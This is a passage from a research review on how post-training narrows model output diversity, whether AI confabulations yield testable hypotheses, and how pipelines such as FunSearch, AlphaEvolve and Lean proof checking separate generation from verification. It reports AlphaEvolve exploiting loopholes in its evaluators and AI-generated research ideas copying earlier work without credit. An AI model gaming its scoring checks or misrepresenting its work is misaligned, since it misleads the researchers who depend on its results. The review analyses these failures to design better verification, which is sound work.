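Much more research has measured diversity before and after general post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released copies from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 of these models prompts from 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how far apart the answers were on average.

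The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage of post-training removed or restored. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, the Instruct models learn to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

| Models | Imitating examples | Learning preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
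|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences between Think and Instruct largely to the training data. Think was trained to imitate answers from only two other models, and it lost most of its diversity at that stage. Instruct was trained on more varied sources and lost less at first, but then lost more during preference training. The Instruct models started from a Think model that had already lost diversity, which complicates the comparison. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore their diversity, and it made them less accurate on difficult tasks.

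On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model wrote similar stories in more varied language. This difference is a reason for caution about the story results of Banerjee and colleagues, whose measure also counts word sequences.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing by calculating a model's effective number of plausible next words. A model that chose evenly among six words would score six. Post-training reduced the number by a factor of two to five in Llama models, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Giving a base model an opening typical of an assistant, such as "Sure", also narrowed what followed. Yang and colleagues infer that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained.

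### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Wrong answers add to diversity, so a fall in diversity isn't necessarily a loss. Suppose a base model attempts an equation 16 times, giving eight different wrong answers and eight right ones by three methods. After training, all 16 answers are right. The model has lost only errors, unless it has also stopped using some of the three methods.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. The part of the fall in diversity that also appears among correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

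Genuine narrowing accounted for 83% of the fall on a test of following precise instructions and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but only 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. So whether the same training mainly removes errors or good alternatives can depend on the kind of work.

On a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate, because their answers converged on the misconception. A research system whose answers vary little could likewise settle on the accepted explanation of a disease when that explanation is wrong.

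RL-Zero kept its diversity, but its variants solved only 50% to 61% of the school problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Given 16 attempts, they found at least one correct answer for 94% to 97% of the problems, about as often as the other models. A laboratory that can check answers reliably and cheaply might therefore lose little by using RL-Zero, while someone who needs a single trustworthy answer would choose Think.

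Nobody can make this split yet for hypotheses about the nerve disease, because nobody knows which mechanisms are right. If a model stops mentioning the blocked channel, it may have dropped either an error or the correct answer.

### Why this is not evidence about factuality training

Olmo 3's developers trained the models to follow instructions, reason, write programs and produce answers that people prefer, not to make open-ended factual claims more accurate. The results therefore don't show that training a model to be accurate makes it less imaginative. Think's diversity fell most when it learned to imitate two other models, which could happen whether those models' answers were true or false.

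The RL-Zero results even count slightly against the conclusion. Four of the six variants were rewarded for correct mathematics or working programs, yet the six together kept 93% of the base model's diversity. The type of reward mattered, since the programming variants kept 88% on average and the variant rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. However, rewarding correct mathematics is different from rewarding supported claims about biology, and the RL-Zero models gained little accuracy on their first attempts at the school problems.

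Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured the accuracy and diversity of a LLaMA-7B model trained by imitation and of versions trained further with four preference methods. On unfamiliar prompts, two of these methods, including direct preference optimisation, gave the most accurate answers, and the imitation-only model gave the least accurate. Overall diversity was similar across the methods, but diversity of meaning was generally lower after preference training. The preferences came from general instructions and safety examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeking accuracy from that of preference training in general.

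To separate the effect of factuality training from that of preference training in general, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same algorithm. They would train one copy to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair, and the other to prefer an answer for an unrelated reason, such as its style. Specialists would then judge the novelty of hypotheses from both copies without knowing which copy produced each one. If only the copy trained for accuracy lost novelty, factuality training would be the likely cause.

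### The nearest evidence from scientific tasks

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) came closest to that experiment in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, but they varied the training data, not the training method. They built on Kalai and Vempala's theorem that a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. That share indicates how much the data leave out. Uzunoglu and colleagues reasoned that discoveries, like hallucinations, must come from what the data leave out.

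In their main task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure, and had to propose the exact material. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database. The test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers created training sets of equal size and varied the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, from 0% to 100%.

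Models found more new materials when their training data contained more one-off combinations. The same happened in a second task, where models proposed changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The relationship also held when every training set covered the same number of combinations, so variety in the data doesn't explain it. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, the models' confidence became less reliable and the relationship disappeared.

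On materials held out from the 2024 database, more one-off combinations led to more incorrect formulas as well as more discoveries. A developer who reduced hallucination by choosing data with fewer one-off facts might therefore also reduce discoveries. But the wrong formulas in this experiment are failed conjectures, which a test can reject, not invented reports, so the results don't show that a model must invent citations to find new materials. Uzunoglu and colleagues count a discovery only when the model gives the exact material in the database, so they miss any other material that would have worked.

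By contrast, *Structure Liberates* (2026) found that models trained to develop research ideas from reconstructions of how real papers grew out of the work they cite produced more novel and more diverse ideas than models trained on open-ended explorations written by a single model. The proposed explanation is that each real paper leads somewhere different, whereas explorations by one model repeat the same patterns. This fits what happened to Think after it imitated only two models. The result suggests that a developer can tie training closely to the scientific record without making the model's ideas conventional.

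In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), a system instructed to aim for novelty proposed scientific laws that were rarer in the literature but predicted the results of recent papers less well. Some of those laws may be correct but not yet discovered by researchers, but others were probably absent from the literature because they are false, and a novelty score can't distinguish between the two.

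### Keeping accuracy and invention in one model

If factuality training does reduce novelty, a laboratory could use one model to propose hypotheses and another to report facts. Several groups have instead tried to keep different ways of writing within a single model.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes LDC, a 2024 system for generating research ideas with controls for novelty and feasibility. Raising the novelty control from 1 to 4 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 but lowered feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. The developers therefore let the system change the settings from sentence to sentence, emphasising novelty when it describes the method and feasibility when it plans the experiment. A similar control could loosen the model's standards for a proposed mechanism and tighten them for citations, although feasibility is not the same as factual accuracy.

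*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) taught models to switch modes by themselves. A base model and its post-trained version generated each training text together. The base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the post-trained model supplied the rest. The researchers put markers around the base model's contributions and trained the post-trained model on 12,000 such texts. The resulting model inserts the markers as it writes and becomes more inventive between them.

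People judged its stories more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of comparisons. For Llama-3.1 8B, a measure of semantic diversity rose from 0.31 to 0.46, but the stories' relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. When Sahu and colleagues gave a Qwen model this training before reinforcement learning on mathematics, it did 4 to 5 percentage points better than a model without the training. They did not test factual accuracy. The markers would be useful in a research system if they reliably showed where the model was conjecturing, but at present they show only where it is imitating a base model.

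In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) aim to preserve the range of subjects a model writes about while changing how it writes about them. This may matter more for larger models. Among Qwen and Llama models, larger base models wrote more diverse stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, larger models generally wrote less diverse stories than smaller ones. Prompts that asked for variety helped but did not close the gap.

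Their method has three steps:

1. Before post-training, the model learns from documents that begin with a short annotation of their topic, field and other features.
2. During post-training, the model learns to write good answers that match an annotation, but the training does not change how it chooses annotations.
3. In use, the model first picks an annotation and then writes an answer to fit it.

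For the drug question, one attempt might begin with "immune cells" and another with "energy supply", and each would lead to a different mechanism. Springer and colleagues report that the method loses up to six times less diversity than ordinary imitation training. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap with the base model. In principle, a developer could add factuality training at the second step, so that it affected the accuracy of each answer but not the choice of subject. But the annotations have to be there from the start, so the method can't repair an existing model.

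The simplest remedy would be to train a model to be factual by default and tell it to speculate when a scientist wants hypotheses. This would work only if the model still follows that instruction. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested a comparable case with cultural values. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement, such as individual freedom over loyalty to a group, and then asked them to answer from the other side. With more training, the models increasingly failed to do so.

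Most failures occurred because the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. In a small share of failures, they recognised the answer but refused it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability, and the models mostly kept their default view. Dierking and colleagues did not study scientific speculation, but a developer could try similar training there by teaching a factual model to tell which of two sentences reports an established mechanism and which proposes an untested one.

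## Whether confabulated output contains usable hypotheses

If a model loses ideas when it is trained to be accurate, the loss matters only if some of those ideas were worth testing. Glazer and colleagues found that creativity and hallucination overlap inside two models, but they measured creativity mainly with stories, which don't give a laboratory anything to test. The value of channelling confabulation into hypotheses depends on how much of a model's unsupported output a scientist could use.

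A usable hypothesis is specific enough to test, new, and likely enough to be true to be worth testing. A reader can judge from the text whether a hypothesis is specific, but checking whether it is new requires a literature search, and finding out whether it is true requires a test. Many published figures come from people or models reading the output, so they are better evidence of how ideas appear to readers than of how many are true.

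### Judging output by reading it

Yan and colleagues tried to measure the share directly in a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They collected 32,400 concepts generated by language models and 1,080 human judgments, and classed 4.7% of the concepts as creative synthesis.

The 4.7% can include false concepts, since a false mechanism can also look new and make sense. Suppose one in ten of the concepts in this class would pass a decisive test and the rest of the output is worthless. About 0.5% of all the concepts would then be true, which is enough to justify the cost of the perfect, cheap test in the earlier cost model but not the other two tests. If half of the class would pass, all three tests would be worth their cost. Deciding whether the output is worth testing therefore also requires knowing what share of the class would pass, which can only be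 learned by testing. A different model or prompt could also change the 4.7%.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether models could produce concepts that people coined only after the models' training data ended. This is better evidence than a rating, because a model can't have copied a concept that didn't exist yet, and someone later found the concept useful enough to name. Uzunoglu and colleagues similarly tested models on materials that entered a database after the training cutoff. But a model that produces thousands of concepts will match a few later ones by luck, so the number of matches means little without an estimate of how many to expect by chance. The method also misses good ideas that nobody has had yet, which are the kind a laboratory would most like to find.

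Other researchers have tried to define which hallucinations are useful. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) separates "intelligent" hallucinations from "defective" ones and builds on standard creativity tests, which score originality, elaboration, fluency and flexibility. None of these four qualities depends on whether an idea is correct. *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for tolerating some hallucinations and similarly distinguishes factually inconsistent noise from factually novel output. It describes the valuable hallucinations as paths through a model's internal space that look like errors only when people compare them with established knowledge. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose which ideas to test. Whether the blocked channel in the drug example is novel or noise depends on whether it is real, and the sentence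 proposing it would be the same either way.

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for information and write reports, is more cautious, warning that neither novelty scores nor models acting as judges can separate creative recombination from unfounded speculation. Some novelty scores only measure how few known ideas are close to a new one. The survey suggests that researchers register each testable claim in advance with a plan for checking it, link it to its sources, and remove the sources one at a time to see which ones the claim needs. If the system still proposed the blocked channel after researchers removed the only paper that describes the brain's immune cells, that paper would probably not be the reason for the proposal, even though the system cites it.

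A more elaborate generator does not necessarily help. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) found that a speculative multi-agent system had no general advantage over a model that simply revised its own answer. The study, by a secondary-school student, was small, with 180 runs but only two problems.

### False descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, reported what looks like more direct evidence that false statements are useful. They gave seven language models molecules written in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of text, and asked each model to describe them in words. The descriptions contained many errors. The researchers then put a description next to the SMILES text in a new prompt and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the molecule stops HIV from replicating. The questions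 came from five standard datasets on HIV, entry into the brain, failed clinical trials, side effects and toxicity.

They scored the answers by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a random molecule whose correct answer is "yes" than to a random one whose correct answer is "no". Perfect ranking scores 100 and guessing scores 50. A score below 50 means the model tends to rank molecules backwards.

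The table shows each model's average over the five datasets. The middle column shows the model's best average with any of the seven sources of model-written descriptions. The last column shows its average with accurate text compiled from PubChem, a public chemical database.

| Model answering | Notation alone | Best model-written description | PubChem text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
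| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 53.7 | 45.5 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.1 |

Most models in the table did improve over notation alone, as Yuan and colleagues emphasise, but many of the scores are close to 50, and the models with the largest gains started below it. GPT-3.5's descriptions raised Llama-3.1-8B from 41.7 to 60.1, but its original rankings were backwards more often than not, so reversing them would have given 58.3 without any description. Reversing Falcon3-Mamba's original rankings would have given 55.9, more than it scored with any description. No model with a hallucinated description matched the 61.2 that Llama-3-8B scored without one, and hallucinated descriptions from every source lowered Llama-3-8B's score.

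Accurate text also did better than the best hallucinated text for six of the seven models. GPT-4o wrote the most helpful descriptions, which raised scores by 4.1 points on average, while PubChem text raised them by 7.8. This comparison may overstate the benefit of accuracy, because PubChem text includes a compound's name and synonyms. A model that recognises a drug's name can recall what people have written about it instead of working from the structure. PubChem also covered only 88% of the molecules.

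Some of the test sets are too small to support firm conclusions. The set on failed clinical trials has 148 molecules, of which only 11 failed because of toxicity. By a standard formula, random guessing on this set would score between 32 and 68 about 95% of the time. Yet this set accounts for about two fifths of Llama-3.1-8B's 18-point gain.

### Whether falsehood did the work

Even a reliable gain would not show that the errors caused it, because adding a description also lengthens the prompt, restates the notation in words that the model handles better, and may include true statements alongside false ones. To measure how much of the text was false, Yuan and colleagues compared it with descriptions by MolT5, another model, trained on pairs of molecules and text. The text was only 7% to 21% consistent with those descriptions. However, true statements that MolT5 left out would also lower this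 figure, so the low consistency overstates the amount of falsehood by an unknown margin.

They also collected 18,872 "beneficial" cases, in which Falcon3-Mamba answered correctly and with more confidence than when given the notation alone, MolT5's text or PubChem's text. A separate model classified 85% of the errors as wrong statements about the molecule's structure. This would suggest that structural errors helped only if they were less common in the descriptions that didn't help.

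The results for individual datasets suggest a simpler explanation for many of these cases. Adding a description may mostly have made Falcon3-Mamba more likely to answer "no", whatever the description said. In the HIV dataset, where "no" is correct for 96% of the molecules, a description helped about 80% of the time. In the dataset on entry into the brain, where "yes" is correct for 84%, it helped about 19% of the time. An overall shift toward "no" would not change the ROC-AUC scores, which depend only on how a model ranks the molecules, but it would produce thousands of apparently helpful hallucinations.

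Better controls could show whether the errors in a description help the model. Researchers could compare the original description with a corrected version, a description of a different molecule, and neutral text of the same length. If the original worked better than all three, its errors would be the likely reason. Galitsky's test of inventions needs the same kind of control.

Even a positive result would not show that confabulated output contains usable hypotheses. Nobody tested the sentences about molecules as hypotheses. They were inputs that might improve a prediction, and a false sentence can do that, just as a wrong hint can lead someone to the right answer in a quiz. A positive result would be a reason to try unusual text in prompts, but it would not help a laboratory decide which of a model's claims to investigate.

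### What hallucination means in protein design

David Baker's imaginary proteins are a much stronger case of useful "hallucination", but here the word means a deliberate search. The group began with a neural network that predicts the distances between the parts of a protein from its amino-acid sequence. For a random sequence, the predicted distances are vague because such a sequence usually has no stable shape. A program made a small random change to the sequence, ran the network again, and usually kept the change if the predicted shape became sharper. After thousands of these steps, the network predicted that the sequence would fold into a definite structure.

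The group then tested 129 designs by putting them into microbes, and 27 gave well-behaved proteins whose optical measurements were consistent with the predicted structures. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions.

About one design in five therefore passed the laboratory's first serious tests, far above the 2% assumed for the bold generator in the cost model. This result does not justify expecting the same rate from a language model's confabulations. Each design came from a long search guided by a network trained on real protein structures, so it had some support before anyone made it. The designs also only had to fold, and a much smaller share might have bound to a target or treated a disease.

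The experiment shows that a network can produce good candidates that are very different from anything in nature when it has a relevant score to optimise and a laboratory can test the results. There is no comparable score for the blocked channel, only the plausibility of the wording.

### Ideas that reviewers rated as novel

Research ideas in computer science are closer to what a language model would propose in practice. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small test, experts could not tell which ones a person had written. In the main study, 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing their origin and rated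 the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. They may have found the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure.

These proposals were presented as conjectures, so the ratings are not direct evidence about confabulations that a system presents as fact. They do test the main promise of channelling, that a model left free to propose ideas will produce some that experts would not have written themselves.

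Reviewers saw only a small, carefully chosen part of the output. For each topic, the system retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, with instructions not to repeat earlier ones. After Si and colleagues removed ideas that were too similar to others, only about 5% remained, or roughly 200 per topic. A laboratory that assumed no repeats, as the cost model did, would have overestimated the number of distinct ideas twentyfold.

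The system then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. In a test on real conference submissions, it told an accepted paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time. When one of the researchers chose 49 ideas by hand from the same output, only 17 were among the system's 49 picks. The high novelty ratings therefore describe ideas that survived a selection and don't measure the quality of free generation in general.

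A reviewer who rates an idea's novelty is also making a claim about the literature, and can easily get it wrong. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents, instead of rating the documents for novelty. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. These documents did not credit the original papers, whose authors confirmed the matches. Most of the remaining documents also resembled earlier work to some degree.

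The two studies don't contradict each other, since a reviewer rating a few proposals will miss many papers that someone searching for a match would find. But they show that expert judgments of novelty are weak evidence that an idea is new. A copied idea may work, because someone has already made it work, but it adds almost nothing to what researchers know. A system that presents it as new also misrepresents the literature. A search can expose the copying before anyone runs an experiment, but it can't show that a new mechanism is wrong.

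### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ratings would change once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, who did not know whether a person or the model had written them. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects. The table shows the average scores out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas before and after the work.

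| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but there were so few projects that the difference could easily be due to chance. The human lead becomes significant on most measures if all 181 reviews are treated as separate results, but the four or five reviews of each project are not independent, so comparing by project is safer. The study therefore provides good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas at first, but little evidence that the AI ideas were worse in the end.

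Si and colleagues looked for the reasons in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see whether it worked. One AI proposal, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a basic prompt that asked the model to show empathy. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, weak measures and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

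Some AI ideas appealed to reviewers partly because they proposed experiments that nobody was going to run. One reviewer liked a proposal about cultural role-play because it promised ratings by native speakers of many languages. The researcher who carried it out used a model to do the rating instead, and a later reviewer criticised the substitution. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. Excluding those six did not change the main result, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the fall.

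The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the researchers kept the methods as proposed. Reviewers may have recognised familiar techniques more easily in a finished project, as Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest. They may also have marked a method down for novelty because it had performed badly. The overall score after the experiments was closely related to all the others. Either explanation would make the first novelty scores less trustworthy.

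For a research pipeline, the most worrying result may be that scores before the experiments were mostly only weakly related to scores afterwards. For the AI ideas, the more exciting a proposal had seemed, the lower its excitement score tended to be afterwards. If even experts who spend time on each proposal can't pick out the ones that will work, a ranking step based on similar impressions may save much less money than the cost model implied.

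These results cover only ideas about prompting, a field where a clever trick can work for reasons nobody predicted, and the study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models. The study also tested only top-ranked ideas, so it can't show how many of the 4,000 raw ideas per topic would have succeeded.

Finding the share of confabulated candidates that are true would require testing a random sample of the raw output, including ideas that nobody likes. When the share is small, the sample has to be large. If 2% of candidates are true, a random sample of 100 will contain no true ones about 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that the share is below 1%, a laboratory would have to test about 300 candidates and find them all false. At 100 hours of expert work each, that would take 30,000 hours. If a computer could check each candidate in a second, the same test would take five minutes.

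## How pipelines separate generation from verification

Some research problems do let a computer check each candidate in seconds. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, is a pipeline for problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. A language model proposes programs, and a separate evaluator "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas". The system repeats four steps:

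1. A researcher supplies a scoring program and a simple first attempt at a solution.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier programs, shows them to the model in order of score and asks for a better version.
3. It runs the new program, and discards it if it takes too long, uses too much memory or produces an invalid output.
4. It stores the remaining programs with their scores. High-scoring programs are more likely to appear in later prompts.

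### Scoring programs automatically

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, on a grid where each point has *n* coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2. A line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters at the other. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can confirm the result with about 131,000 look-ups, one for each pair.

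False candidates do little harm here. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast model instead of a better, slower one, and generated about a million programs. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set, but the others wasted nothing more than computing time.

In FunSearch, the model wrote only a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed routine then added points in order of priority and skipped any point that would complete a line. A bad priority function could therefore produce a small cap set but never an invalid one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that restricting the model in this way generally improved the results, partly because it left fewer opportunities for mistakes. FunSearch relies on free guessing, but it still prevents errors in the parts of a program that people already know how to write.

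A high score is weaker evidence in FunSearch's other main application, packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, that rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The researchers tested FunSearch's rule on data not used in the search, so the improvement is real for items of that kind. But while the 512-point cap set itself proves that a cap set of that size exists, the packing score is an estimate that might not hold for a warehouse with a different mix of items.

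AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can revise entire files of code instead of one short function, and typically needs thousands of samples instead of millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It usually wrote search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and its score was the quality of what it found. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model could thus lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

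Weaker models can be useful when a strict evaluator filters out their bad proposals, provided they also produce some good ones. On one simpler problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to reach a good result, but its price per word was 15 to 30 times lower. Beating the published record this way cost a few dollars. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

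### Keeping the score out of the generator's reach

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem description, an initial program and an evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that the system cannot modify that function. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example in which a program proposes centres for a set of circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed answers and calculates the circles' radius itself. The generator cannot invent a result because it never reports one. In the drug example, an equivalent pipeline would take the level of the inflammatory protein directly from the laboratory's instruments, never from text written by the model.

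The evaluator can still be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of solutions. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass. AlphaEvolve found loopholes of this type, and others in set-ups that relied on answers from cheap language models. A search that tries thousands of programs and favours high scores is very likely to find a loophole if one exists, so testing the evaluator on random wrong answers can badly underestimate how often it will pass wrong answers after a long search.

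When the goal is to make existing code faster, the evaluator has to check correctness as well as speed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) does this for software that computes on encrypted data. The system compiles and scores each new version and returns only top-ranked, correct programs to the pool. A version that is fast because it skips part of the calculation should therefore be excluded, if the tests cover the part it skipped.

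In AlphaEvolve, people design the search loop and the model only generates candidates. Some newer systems let a coding agent, a model that can run programs and edit files, manage the search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system that periodically clears the agent's working memory, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas. When the generator has this much freedom, it is more important that it can't edit the evaluator.

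### From a high score to a proof

A score on finitely many cases doesn't prove a general theorem. *Evolving Local Corrections* leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended problem, treat the resulting constructions as conjectures, and supply the proofs.

Georgiev and colleagues automated more of this process for Kakeya sets. In their version of the problem, space consists of finitely many points whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that construct such sets for any suitable prime, and the evaluator measured the sets for many large primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived a formula for their size and wrote a proof of it, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. For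 the three-dimensional case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into code that a proof checker accepted.

The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. The pipeline ran its least demanding test on every candidate and kept the more demanding ones for the few that looked promising. Google DeepMind has since brought formal checking closer to the search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines formal checking with teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

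### What a proof checker settles

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, presenting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, some to repair a proof or correct a statement.

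About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. The mathematics blog Xena notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three withdrawn papers did. A proof checker reliably catches a sign error that breaks a proof, because the next step no longer follows. Without a proof checker, readers have to find the error, and other papers may build on it in the meantime. Three withdrawals within a day are also little indication of how many errors remain in the papers without code.

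A proof checker finds mistakes that human reviewers miss. The company Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof took tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that during this work the company found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

The checker itself can have bugs. Xena mentions one that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Such bugs are rare, so Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement. The greater risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem in the paper.

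To illustrate the problem, Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Trying to prove it would expose the mistake, because no proof could pass.

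A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the code for Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents that are multiples of four. Lean would accept Fermat's own proof, which settles those cases, but most of the theorem would remain unproved. Similarly, one paper in OpenAI's release presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. This may partly explain why Quanta Magazine puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third instead of 45%.

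Checking that the statement is right can take a lot of work. Axiom's version of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This reasoning is sensible for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, but it gives much less assurance for a new conjecture, because nobody knows beforehand whether the intended statement is true.

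### The cost of checking and understanding proofs

Formal proofs used to take so long to write that few mathematicians bothered. Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company had reduced this to 30 hours. Checking the result was a much smaller task, but the proof ran to 13 million lines. Xena reports that the check was possible only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It also describes running the code in isolation, because a program written by an AI system could in theory delete the user's files. Rejecting a false candidate can therefore require hardware and security precautions as well as time.

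A valid proof may also teach people very little at first. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) discusses a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that is about 17 million lines of Lean. Independent researchers compiled it within hours but expect that understanding it may take years.

### Mechanical checks on scientific explanations

*AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to explanations in physics. The system starts with known axioms and a formula they cannot explain, all written as polynomial equations. It searches for a missing axiom that would make the formula derivable, and confirms each candidate algebraically. In tests, it could recover axioms the researchers had removed from theories explaining Kepler's third law and several other laws.

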